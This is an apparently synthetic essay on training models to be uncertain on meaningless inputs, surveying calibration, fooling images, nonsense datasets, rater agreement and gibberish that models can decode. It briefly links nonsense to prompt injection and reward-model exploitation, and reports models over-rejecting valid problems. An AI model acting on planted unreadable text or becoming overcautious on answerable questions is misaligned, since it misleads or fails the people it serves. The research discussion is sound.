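# Using human judgments of meaninglessness to train model uncertainty

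## Confident answers to meaningless inputs, and the proposed remedy

A reading-comprehension model takes a paragraph and a question, and marks the words in the paragraph that answer the question. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) gave one such model a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla, who received $100,000 from John Jacob Astor IV to develop a lighting system and spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs. The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model marked "Colorado Springs experiments" and gave that answer a probability of 0.78. They then used a method they call input reduction to cut the question down to the word "did". The model marked the same three words, and the probability rose to 0.91.

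Nobody can tell what the question "did" means. Other models label television static as a lion, or describe the properties of things that do not exist. Here, an input is meaningless if people say that no answer to the task could be right or wrong for it. Under one proposed remedy, developers use these human judgments to train the model to be uncertain or decline to answer when people see no meaning in an input, and to keep its answer when people see no relevant difference between two inputs. The proposal bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because a system that confidently answers meaningless inputs misleads the people who rely on it.

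### Confidence and entropy

A classifier is a model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. It computes a raw score $z_k$ for each answer $k$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model's confidence is the probability of the answer it chooses, which is the largest $p_k$. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, the classifier cannot lower all of them at once. A classifier that sorts images into ten digits gives at least one digit a probability of 0.1 or more, even for a picture of a shoe. It cannot output "none of these" unless its developers add that as an extra answer, called a reject class.

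Entropy takes in the whole distribution and measures how evenly the model spreads its probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and outputs probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The entropy is 0.030 + 0.078 + 0.046, or about 0.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Equal probabilities would give $\ln 3$, or about 1.10 nats, the maximum for three answers.

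### What calibration covers

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, in the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 should be correct. To measure the error, they sort predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the $n$ predictions:

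$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

By this measure, a small image network from 1998 did well, while a 110-layer network from 2016 was far more confident than accurate. Guo and colleagues suggest this happens because a large network that already classifies nearly every training example correctly can still reduce its training loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 1. The pattern did not last, at least for images. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the most recent classifiers at the time were among the best calibrated.

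These results concern in-distribution inputs, which come from the same source as the training data. They give little evidence that a model will be well calibrated on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) points out that classifiers tend to give confident predictions on anomalous inputs. Meaningless inputs are typically out-of-distribution, but many out-of-distribution inputs have a meaning. For example, a pencil drawing of a frog is out-of-distribution for a classifier that has seen only photographs, but "frog" is still the right answer.

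Calibration is also hard to define for meaningless inputs, because it compares confidence with the rate of being right, and no answer to a meaningless input counts as right. Scoring every answer as wrong would make the calibrated confidence zero, which a softmax over real answers cannot produce. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a study of false premises in prompts, lists calibration among the methods that "do not address input validity". Temperature scaling, the usual fix for overconfidence, divides every score by one constant fitted on held-out data. This corrects the average confidence over that data but leaves the confidence in a case like "did" largely unchanged.

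### Why confidence on such inputs is a by-product

Ordinary training minimizes a loss of this form, where $x_i$ is a training input and $y_i$ its correct label:

$$L = -\sum_i \ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Every term in the training loss includes a correct label. A noise image has no correct label, so it never enters the sum, and training neither rewards nor penalizes the model's output for it. Softmax still assigns probabilities to the labels, and these depend on how the model's scores happen to extend from regions with training data to regions without any.

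*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common family of networks gives one class a probability approaching 1 as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. The simplest units in a ReLU network output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every score changes linearly with the input. Since the regions are convex and finite in number, a straight path from the origin eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there each score changes at a constant rate, so the lead of the fastest-growing score increases without limit and the probability of its class approaches 1. Dividing the scores by a constant does not prevent this, because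 the lead still grows without limit.

The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in a region. It does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and cannot go to infinity. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored examples, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data. So overconfidence far from the data results from particular designs, and a different design or loss could change it.

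### The rubbish images of 2014

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported this problem before the proof existed, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They described a "rubbish class" of degenerate inputs that a person would put in none of the training categories, and wanted models to give these inputs a "high-entropy (nearly uniform)" output. They then gave 10,000 samples of random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits. On 98.35% of the samples, it gave some digit a probability above 0.5, and its average confidence in those cases was 92.8%. Nearly half of these answers were 5s, and none were 8s.

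In the same month, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images by mutating them at random and keeping whichever ones raised a network's confidence in some class. They had hoped for recognizable pictures. Within 50 generations they instead had static for every digit that a digit-recognition network labeled with at least 99.99% confidence. A network trained on 1.3 million photographs was harder to fool with static (median confidence 21.59% after 20,000 generations), but its median confidence reached 88.11% on evolved images with regular patterns. These patterned images shared features with the classes the network assigned them. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. The network responded to features that distinguish a class from other classes, even when the rest of the object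 was missing.

Nguyen and colleagues explain this by arguing that a classifier learns boundaries between classes, and the region on one side of a boundary can be vastly larger than the part that real examples occupy. An image can therefore lie deep inside the "baseball" region while being far from any real image of a baseball.

### The remedy and its two halves

When the Tesla question is reduced to "did", people see that it is meaningless, but the model keeps its answer. The opposite mismatch was already known when the rubbish images appeared. Researchers had altered a photograph of a lion too slightly for anyone to notice, and a network relabeled it a library. The proposed remedy addresses both problems. On meaningless inputs, training should raise the model's entropy or lead it to decline to answer. When inputs differ only in ways people consider irrelevant, training should produce invariance,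 meaning the same output for each. For example, replacing "money" with "cash" in the Tesla question should not change the answer, but deleting everything except "did" should lower the model's confidence. Human judgment is meant to distinguish the two cases, because a program cannot do so from the size of an edit; removing a single name can make a question unanswerable.

"Uncertain" can mean several things when applied to a language model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model generates one at a time from the confidence it states in words ("I am 80% sure") and from behavior such as hedging or refusing. Users normally see only the text. The signals can disagree, and according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which one looks better calibrated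 can depend on the measurement method, even for the same answers.

Training can instill stated confidence. The prompts in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) paired arithmetic answers with lines such as "Confidence: 59%". When the researchers replaced the numbers with words, arbitrary names like "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest". A model's confidence words mean whatever training has tied them to, which may be very little. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models from four open families stated higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers.

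Stronger models do better on a different test. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 models and scored their stated probabilities by squared distance from the outcome. The best two models matched a human volunteer, while five scored worse than if they had guessed at random and stated 25% confidence. Some questions had answers the models could not know, such as the color of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day, and on these the strong models lowered their confidence to about 25%. The kiosk does have a color, though, and admitting ignorance of a fact is a different skill from noticing that a question has no answer.

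A classifier without a reject class can signal that nothing fits only by giving every class equal probability. A language model can write that the question makes no sense, and it can be quite certain of this, so high entropy over its next word would be the wrong target. Developers aim instead for abstention, which *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) ranks as equal in importance to answering correctly. Most benchmarks discourage abstention because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score.

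### Four premises

The argument for the remedy depends on four premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

People must be able to identify meaningless inputs reliably. "Did" is an easy case. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) distinguishes pure nonsense ("settling dog transparent") from odd sentences that make sense in a suitable context, and suggests that existing collections of nonsense may mix the two. A model trained on such a mixture could learn to reject unusual but meaningful requests.

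The argument also requires that a good model be uncertain on these inputs. Hein and colleagues treat low confidence far from the training data as close to a minimal requirement, because it lets a system hand a strange case to a doctor or to another sensor. The Tesla example suggests an objection. "Colorado Springs experiments" was the correct answer to the original question, and input reduction removes a word only if the model's answer stays the same. The model is therefore exactly as accurate on the shortened questions as on the full ones when scored against the original answers. A defender could call 0.91 a reasonable estimate of the chance that the model's answer fits what the questioner had in mind. That defense works if confidence is a forecast of agreement with an answer key, but not if it is meant to tell users whether the model has understood a question, which is how people tend to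 read it.

Training on some meaningless inputs must also carry over to others, since nobody can list them all. The 2014 experiments were discouraging. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network until it made no errors on random noise, without making it worse at recognizing digits, but one small calculated adjustment to the noise could fool it again. Nguyen and colleagues gave their digit network an eleventh class for fooling images and retrained it through 15 rounds, but an evolutionary algorithm kept producing new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. Retraining worked far better on the photograph network, where median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But that network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures, made by people with the same image generator, into the fooling class, so it had apparently learned to detect the generator's style rather than meaninglessness.

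The last premise is that the training improves conduct that matters for alignment. The most direct example is honesty about ignorance, which means telling people when the model has no basis for an answer. Many models still fail to do this. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on users' own devices and found that it confidently answered 69.1% of 110 questions that contained a false premise. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested 21 models on invented terms and found that none abstained reliably, although models often recognized that a term did not exist when asked about that directly. Not all models have this fault, however. Arena, a model-evaluation platform, reports how often models clearly pushed back on BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense questions built from real terminology. The rates ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was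 also one of the three models grading the replies. Arena interprets this range as a sign that developers can train for this ability.

A model resists manipulation if nobody can steer it with inputs in which other people would not see what the model sees. Nguyen and colleagues imagined an intruder showing white noise to a face-recognition camera. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* connects accepting nonsense with prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a model's input to redirect it. That connection is plausible, but it is a journalist's inference, not an experimental result.

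Sound reward signals matter because developers often train one model against the scores of another, called a reward model. As in Nguyen and colleagues' evolution, whatever scores high survives. If the reward model gives high scores to meaningless answers, the model that people use can learn to produce them.

In each of these areas, training might only hide the fault. A model could become uncertain about every kind of nonsense in its training set but stay confident on other kinds, or it could decline more questions of every sort. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, saw something like the second outcome after changing only the prompt. They retested four models on mechanics problems, some of them physically impossible, this time offering "flawed" as a reply and asking the models to identify the defect. Three of the models rejected significantly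 more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones. Rejection rates are therefore hard to interpret without the refusal rate on answerable questions. In the on-device audit, that rate was reassuringly low, at 0.7% of 150 questions.

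## What people judge to be meaningless, and how far they agree

Human judgments can serve as a training signal only if people roughly agree. Agreement is harder to reach than the one-word Tesla question suggests, partly because "meaningless" covers at least six kinds of input.

| Kind | Example | Can any answer be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Word salad | "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the" | No. The words make no statement. |
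| Category mistake | "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" | Philosophers disagree. "False" may be right. |
| Impossible but intelligible statement | "A chicken lived in a bird's beak" | Yes. It is false. |
| False premise | "When did George stop smoking?", if George never smoked | No date is right, but a correction is. |
| Missing information | "Ana gave away three apples. How many does she have left?" | Not until someone says how many she had. |
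| Image of nothing | Television static, shown to a classifier of animals | No. |

The last column depends on the task. A system that judges whether statements are true should call the chicken sentence false, with high confidence. A translation system should also handle the "colorless green ideas" sentence easily, since it can be translated into French word by word. If developers label a sentence "meaningless" without regard to the task, they can train a model to be uncertain where a right answer exists.

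### Meaningless or merely false

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake". One of his examples is "Saturday is in bed", which is grammatical, although a day is not the sort of thing that can be in bed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, most philosophers of the 1940s and 1950s accepted Ryle's view that such sentences are meaningless. W. V. Quine disagreed, and in 1960 he called that view "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky held that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless, and he used this to argue that grammar is independent of meaning. By 1965 he had decided that such sentences are ungrammatical, but most linguists still seem to hold his 1957 view.

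The philosopher Ofra Magidor argues against the view that category mistakes are meaningless in *Category mistakes are meaningful* (2009) and in later work. "The thing I am thinking about is green" is an ordinary sentence if the speaker is thinking about a pen, but a category mistake if the speaker is thinking about the number two. What the sentence means does not depend on the speaker's private thoughts, so if it has a meaning in the first case, it also has one in the second. "John dreamt that the number two is green" also makes sense as a report of a dream, which is hard to explain if "the number two is green" means nothing.

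If these sentences do have a meaning, something else must be wrong with them. One promising account is that "is green" presupposes that its subject has a color, much as "George stopped smoking" presupposes that George used to smoke. On this account, category mistakes and false premises have the same defect. It correctly predicts that "If numbers have colors then the number two is green" sounds less odd, because the sentence supplies the missing assumption. Obvious falsehood is a simpler explanation, but it is less promising because it fits badly. "2 + 2 = 5" is obviously false and does not sound odd in the same way, while "The number two isn't green" ought to be true and sounds just as odd as "The number two is green".

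This dispute affects how to train a classifier that must label statements true or false. If Ryle was right, the classifier should give each label a probability of one half on "The number two is green", but if the sentence is false, it should answer "false" with near certainty. The dispute matters much less for a language model that can write a reply, because "numbers don't have colors" is a good answer either way.

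The account also implies that people can disagree without anyone being careless. "The priest is pregnant" is a category mistake to someone who assumes that all priests are men, but an ordinary statement to someone who knows that some churches ordain women. Category mistakes also vary between languages. Hebrew has a verb used only for picking grapes, so applying it to dates is a category mistake with no English counterpart.

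### Scrambled sentences

Scrambling real sentences is an easy way to make large amounts of nonsense. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, defined nine destructive transformations, edits after which none of a task's labels should apply. Some sort, reverse or shuffle the words. Others delete or replace the half of the words that matter least to a model's answer. One feeds the text to a crude translation system trained on examples of only one label, which produces garbled sentences containing words typical of that label.

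They then tested whether the edits worked by asking crowd workers to mark 900 altered and 900 unaltered sentences as valid or invalid, where "invalid" meant incomprehensible. Three workers judged each sentence, and the majority decided. The workers rejected 94% to 96% of the sorted, reversed and shuffled sentences, 86% of those with the less important half deleted, 80% of the machine-garbled ones, and 8% of the unaltered ones. The rate was lower for machine-garbled sentences because some, such as "The relationship of this is not a thing in the beginning", are bad English that a patient reader can almost follow.

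In another test, workers did the same task as the classifier on 450 sentence pairs in which one sentence had undergone a destructive transformation. They reconstructed that sentence as best they could and said whether it followed from the other sentence, contradicted it or did neither. They chose the correct label 35% of the time, compared with 77% for intact pairs and 33% expected from random guessing.

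This is good evidence that scrambling leaves people with almost no usable information, at least in this task. It is weaker evidence for other tasks, because workers in the validity check said whether they could understand a sentence, not whether the task still had an answer. After sorting, one film review reads "a by-the-numbers do effort enhance franchise much n't that the to wo". Most people would call that incomprehensible, yet many would guess that the reviewer disliked the film, although Gupta and colleagues did not ask anyone to guess. A model that labels this review negative may be using evidence that people would accept too.

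The 8% becomes a problem when the same procedure is applied to ordinary traffic. If one input in 100 were nonsense, and workers were as accurate as they were here, about eight of every nine inputs they rejected would be meaningful. Scrambling avoids this problem because the developer knows which sentences were scrambled. But then human judgment only checks the scrambling method, and the model trains on the kinds of nonsense that are easy to generate with a program.

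### Sentences collected as nonsense

Linguists have built datasets of odd sentences, by hand or from templates, that are closer to what a person might type. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Katrina Olsen and Sebastian Padó took 40 sentences from each of five such datasets. One dataset adds adjectives that are supposed to make a sentence impossible. Another gives human actions to things ("Some cake was talking about Brian"). The other three contain implausible subject-verb-object combinations, objects with impossible relative sizes, and altered metaphors ("The date was a bus").

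Sixteen crowd workers rated how much sense the sentences made, from 1 ("nonsensical") to 7 ("makes sense"), with four ratings per sentence. After each rating, the worker read a short context that one of two small language models had written to make the sentence sensible, and rated the sentence again.

Without context, the ratings were spread almost evenly over the scale and averaged about 3.9. With context, the average rose to about 5.4. Olsen and Padó report that 45.5% of the sentences counted as purely nonsensical without context and 24.5% with it. They do not say which ratings counted as purely nonsensical, but they cannot have counted only the lowest, because just 56 of the 800 ratings in context were 1s. The figures would fit if they counted every rating below the midpoint, in which case the 45.5% overstates how much pure nonsense there was.

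Ratings also differed between datasets. Both raters gave the top score to 36% of the examples with impossible adjectives, including "You use a false needle to draw a thread." The sentences in which things act like people came closest to real nonsense. Adding a context sharply raised the ratings of some sentences. Both raters gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" a 1 on its own and a 6 with a context, such as lightning that made the objects in a portrait appear to run. No context made sense of "The posterity conducts the origin."

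The context effect may be overstated. The same person rated the sentence twice in a row, the second time just after reading a text written to justify it, and may have felt that a higher number was expected. The contexts also made the sentence easy to make sense of, since almost anything can happen in a story about enchanted cakes. A user who types the cake sentence into a search engine has not supplied that story. For training, it matters whether people can make sense of an input in the setting where the model receives it, and neither percentage measures that.

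Olsen and Padó found poor agreement between raters. They used Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order pairs of sentences by how much sense they make. Tau is 1 if the raters order every pair the same way, 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce, and −1 if they order every pair in opposite ways. It was 0.164, both with and without context. If there were no ties, the raters would have ordered 58% of pairs the same way and 42% in opposite ways. So two people can both recognize word salad but agree little about how to rank sentences that are merely strange.

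### Why a model's own probabilities cannot replace raters

Since human ratings are noisy and expensive, a developer might hope to do without them. A language model already assigns a probability to any string of words $w_1, \dots, w_N$ by multiplying the probabilities of the words (strictly, the tokens) one after another:

$$P(s) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

A program can't reliably identify meaningless strings by setting a probability threshold, even though nonsense should be improbable. Each added word multiplies a string's probability by a number below 1, so a long sensible sentence can be less probable than a short piece of gibberish. Dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of words helps a little, but a deeper problem remains.

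Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, describe it by treating a string as the product of a message $m$ that someone wants to convey and a variable $g$ for whether they convey it grammatically:

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

A string can therefore be improbable because its grammar is bad or because few people want to say such a thing. The language model GPT-2 gives the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth rarely write about several moons. Hu and colleagues pooled sentences from five datasets and tried five scores based on probability. A random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. Accuracy rose to about 80% when the comparison was between grammatical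 and ungrammatical versions of the same sentence, but a system that receives one strange input has no corrected version to compare it with.

Their experiments concern grammar, but *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) also tested sense. In one of its 50 sets of sentences, John craves a glass of "cold water", "cold beer", "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops". All eight models assigned lower probabilities, on average, to semantically odd endings such as "cold laptops" than to ungrammatical ones. For seven of the eight, endings such as "cold tears", which a person can understand, were statistically indistinguishable from the ungrammatical ones. The ranges overlapped so much that no cutoff separated the conditions. Leivada and colleagues dispute the use of matched pairs to measure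 a model's grammar, which Hu and colleagues defend, but both sets of results count against applying a probability threshold to single strings.

Worse, the errors can be systematic. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is unlikely, with the same sentence ending in "brake", which is impossible. Brakes have more to do with cars than explorers do. On pairs of this type, every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. In a family of models ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, none performed above chance on these pairs at any point in training. The same models did much better when the possible sentence described something typical, such as a doctor discovering a cure.

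Michaelov and colleagues tested only base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, so their result is weak evidence about whether a current assistant would notice the problem with the brake if asked. But asking a model can also give biased results. When Olsen and Padó had their two small models rate the same 200 sentences, both rated them much more harshly than people did, and one gave a score of 1 most often. A developer who used these models as raters would label many odd but meaningful sentences as nonsense. Stronger models may come closer to human ratings, but a developer would still need human ratings to check.

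### Pictures of nothing

Images raise the opposite doubt, that people may see more in "meaningless" pictures than researchers assumed. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, took 48 of the patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool a network, and told people that a machine had labeled each one as a familiar object. Given the machine's label and a random alternative, people picked the machine's label 74% of the time. When all 48 labels were on the screen at once, 88% of participants matched the machine more often than chance. That figure was 90% when the researchers didn't mention the machine and just asked "What is this?" People also had to find which of several images of what looked like television static went with a label such as "robin", and even then 81% of participants beat chance.

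Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed these data and objected to how agreement was counted. With 48 images and 48 labels, a participant who matched the machine on two images counted as agreeing with it. By that standard, 45% of blindfolded participants would also count as agreeing. Average agreement was only about 10%, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on half of the images. For the static images, average agreement was 29%, compared with 12.5% by chance.

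In new experiments, Dujmović and colleagues showed people a glowing orange curve that the network had labeled "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. They offered "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all contain a similar shape. Across ten images with such closely matched options, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, where chance was 25%. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time, apparently because they could use color and shape to rule out bad options, an ability that falls far short of recognizing a volcano.

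The reply is convincing on the degree of agreement, but it does not show that every image is meaningless, and it suggests that some are not. The picture labeled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, and people tended to say so. On 21 of the 48 images, however, agreement was at or below chance. Like the collections of odd sentences, the set is a mixture, and a developer who trained a network to be uncertain on all of it would also make the network uncertain about images that people can recognize, such as the fence.

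Participants in both experiments had to choose a label, like a classifier without a reject class, and were not asked whether the images showed anything. Their answers therefore show which label fits best, but not whether any label fits.

### Training on disagreement

Disagreement among raters does not make their labels useless. Suppose a classifier has $K$ possible answers, a share $q$ of raters call an input meaningless, and the rest choose answer $y$. A developer can represent "meaningless" by equal probabilities for all answers, and train on the average of the raters' verdicts. The target for each answer $k$ is then

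$$t_k = (1-q)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{q}{K}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the raters' answer and 0 for the others. The usual training loss, $-\sum_k t_k \ln p_k$, is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the target. With three answers and 30% of raters calling the input meaningless, the model should give $y$ a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each.

A yes/no label from a majority vote discards this information. If 30% of people find a sentence meaningless, a random panel of three will still label it meaningless 22% of the time. The model then trains toward complete uncertainty about a sentence that most people understand. These errors partly cancel over a large dataset, but they weaken the contrast the model is supposed to learn, so it tends to become moderately uncertain about everything odd rather than very uncertain about nonsense and only slightly uncertain about the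 rest.

More raters per input would help. A standard formula gives the reliability $R$ of an average of $k$ ratings when two single ratings correlate at $r$:

$$R = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, Olsen and Padó's tau of 0.164 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.25. At that correlation, four ratings per sentence give a reliability of 0.57, and a developer would need about twelve to reach 0.8. This is a rough estimate. Extra raters also cannot correct an error that most people share, so if nobody thinks of lightning when they read about the thunderstorm and the portrait, twelve raters will call the sentence nonsense, as two did.

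Graded scales preserve distinctions that yes/no questions lose. *STRIVE* (2026) had eight people rate 120 sentences from 1 ("clearly plausible") to 4 ("clearly implausible"). The sentences came in sets of four versions, whose average ratings were 1.21, 1.89, 2.58 and 3.86. If ratings of 1 and 2 are converted to "plausible" and 3 and 4 to "implausible", the two middle versions tend to get different labels, while the last two tend to get the same label despite being almost twice as far apart. The raters could answer "cannot decide", but none ever did. They could interpret even the least plausible sentences, so a developer who treated low plausibility as meaninglessness would mislabel those sentences.

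For images, the dataset CIFAR-10H keeps all the labels that people gave each small photograph, so a network can train on the distribution of labels. The same approach works for blended images. Some training methods average two photographs pixel by pixel and mix their labels in the same proportion, which assumes that a half-and-half blend of a frog and a truck looks half like each. Researchers can instead ask people to label the blend and train the network on their answers. But if the only options are object names, an even split between "frog" and "truck" could mean that the picture might be either one, or that it looks like neither and people were guessing. Raters need a "nothing recognizable" option to distinguish these cases.

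## Inputs that look meaningless to people but carry information

The remedy assumes that a good model is uncertain wherever people see no meaning. But people can fail to see meaning either because there is none or because they haven't found it. Television static has no correct label for an animal classifier to find. A letter in cipher looks like noise to anyone without the key, but it has a correct reading. Training a model to be uncertain about both does no harm on the static, but it may make the model much worse at reading the letter.

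Experiments with models suggest that inputs often still contain an answer when people can't find one. Yet researchers who study nonsense tend to treat people's failure to find an answer as proof that there is none. Gupta and colleagues, for example, checked their destructive transformations by asking whether people could understand the results or still do the task, which measures only what people can recover.

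### Shuffled sentences

Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When they shuffled the words of each review, the model kept its original label 84.8% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. A model trained only on shuffled reviews classified 92.0% of ordinary reviews correctly, compared with 94.0% after ordinary training. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, models trained on shuffled text reached about 97% of normal accuracy.

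RoBERTa had already learned English from ordinary text, but it had to learn to recognize positive reviews by training on shuffled ones. This would have been impossible if shuffling had removed every trace of the reviewers' opinions.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use "the wrong information to arrive at the right answer". That is fair for the sentence pairs, where the answer depends on who did what to whom and a model that only counts shared words ignores this. It is less convincing for reviews, where people can also infer the verdict from a word like "tedious".

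Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, scrambled the words in both sentences of each pair in 100 different ways. When a larger version of RoBERTa labeled the original pair correctly, it also labeled 71% of the scrambled versions correctly. It gave the correct label to at least one scrambled version for 98.7% of the pairs, but this means little because a model guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

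Two experts then labeled 200 scrambled pairs. One got 58% right and the other 38%, where chance is 33%. Sinha and colleagues had picked only pairs that the model got right, so these scores can't be fairly compared with the model's, but they do show that people differ in how well they can label scrambled text. Gupta and colleagues' crowd workers scored 35% on a similar test. A developer who relied on those workers would conclude that the text no longer carried the information needed to label it, although at least one of the two experts could often label scrambled pairs correctly.

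### Gibberish that models can translate

Shuffling leaves every word intact, but Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for strings that look like garbage and that models can still interpret. The search starts with a sentence's words in random order, mixed with exclamation marks. A program then changes one token at a time, keeping the change that most raises the probability that two small language models will translate the string back into the original sentence. In one example, a sentence about the stock price of a company called GoldMine becomes a string of code fragments, German syllables and punctuation.

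Duan and colleagues gave such strings to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked questions about them in plain English. On invented facts, which the models could not have known beforehand, they averaged 80% accuracy, compared with 98% when they saw the original text. On easy arithmetic problems, they averaged 54%, compared with 88%. The models therefore kept 82.0% and 61.6% of their accuracy on the original text.

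Some of this came from words that survived, since shuffled text with junk added already gave 54% on the invented facts and 27% on the arithmetic before any search. The GoldMine string still contains "stock", "price", "20%" and the company's name, so a patient reader could tell how much the price changed, though not that it rose. The search also kept the strings that models could translate, so the strings were selected to carry information. The experiment therefore shows that some gibberish has a correct answer, but gives little evidence of how often it does.

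Duan and colleagues also claim that models can learn to follow instructions from gibberish. They rewrote 1,000 training instructions as unreadable strings and kept the answers readable. The resulting models did about as well in head-to-head comparisons as models trained on readable instructions. But the models apparently learned mostly from the answers. One of them, Llama-3-8B, scored 60% on a set of commonsense questions after training on the answers alone, compared with 58% after training with gibberish instructions and 53% with readable ones.

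### Patterns in images that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs contain patterns which people cannot see but which predict what the photographs show. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

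$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if some correlation remains after the most damaging change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$, such as all changes too small to notice:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any predictive feature, even one that can be reversed by a change to the input that people can't see.

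To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues imperceptibly altered small photographs from ten classes so that a trained network assigned each one to a different class, then labeled each photograph with that wrong class. To a person, the collection looked entirely mislabeled. They trained a new network on it and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. When they had picked the wrong classes at random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance.

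Visible features might account for a little of that accuracy, because the alterations could have made them weakly predictive of the new labels. In a stricter version, every photograph of a given class received the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from visible features would lead it to wrong answers in the test. It still got 43.7% right. The invisible patterns must therefore predict the labels of photographs the network had never seen.

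*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes invisible patterns that are tied to visible ones from patterns that are artifacts of a particular dataset. An artifact predicts labels on test images from the same source but may be useless on images from other sources. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some altered images contain no predictive pattern and fool a network only because of weaknesses specific to its weights. A model's confidence is therefore weak evidence that an input contains information people can't see. Accuracy on new data from a different source is much better evidence.

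### Ciphers

Ciphers are the clearest cases, because their writers meant something by them. In the fall of 2026, people used general-purpose AI models to solve dozens of historical ciphers, according to an AFP story in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Carter Church, an engineer who knew little about codebreaking, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra work on an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Deciphering two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters took six hours, and the text gave the positions of French and allied troops. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

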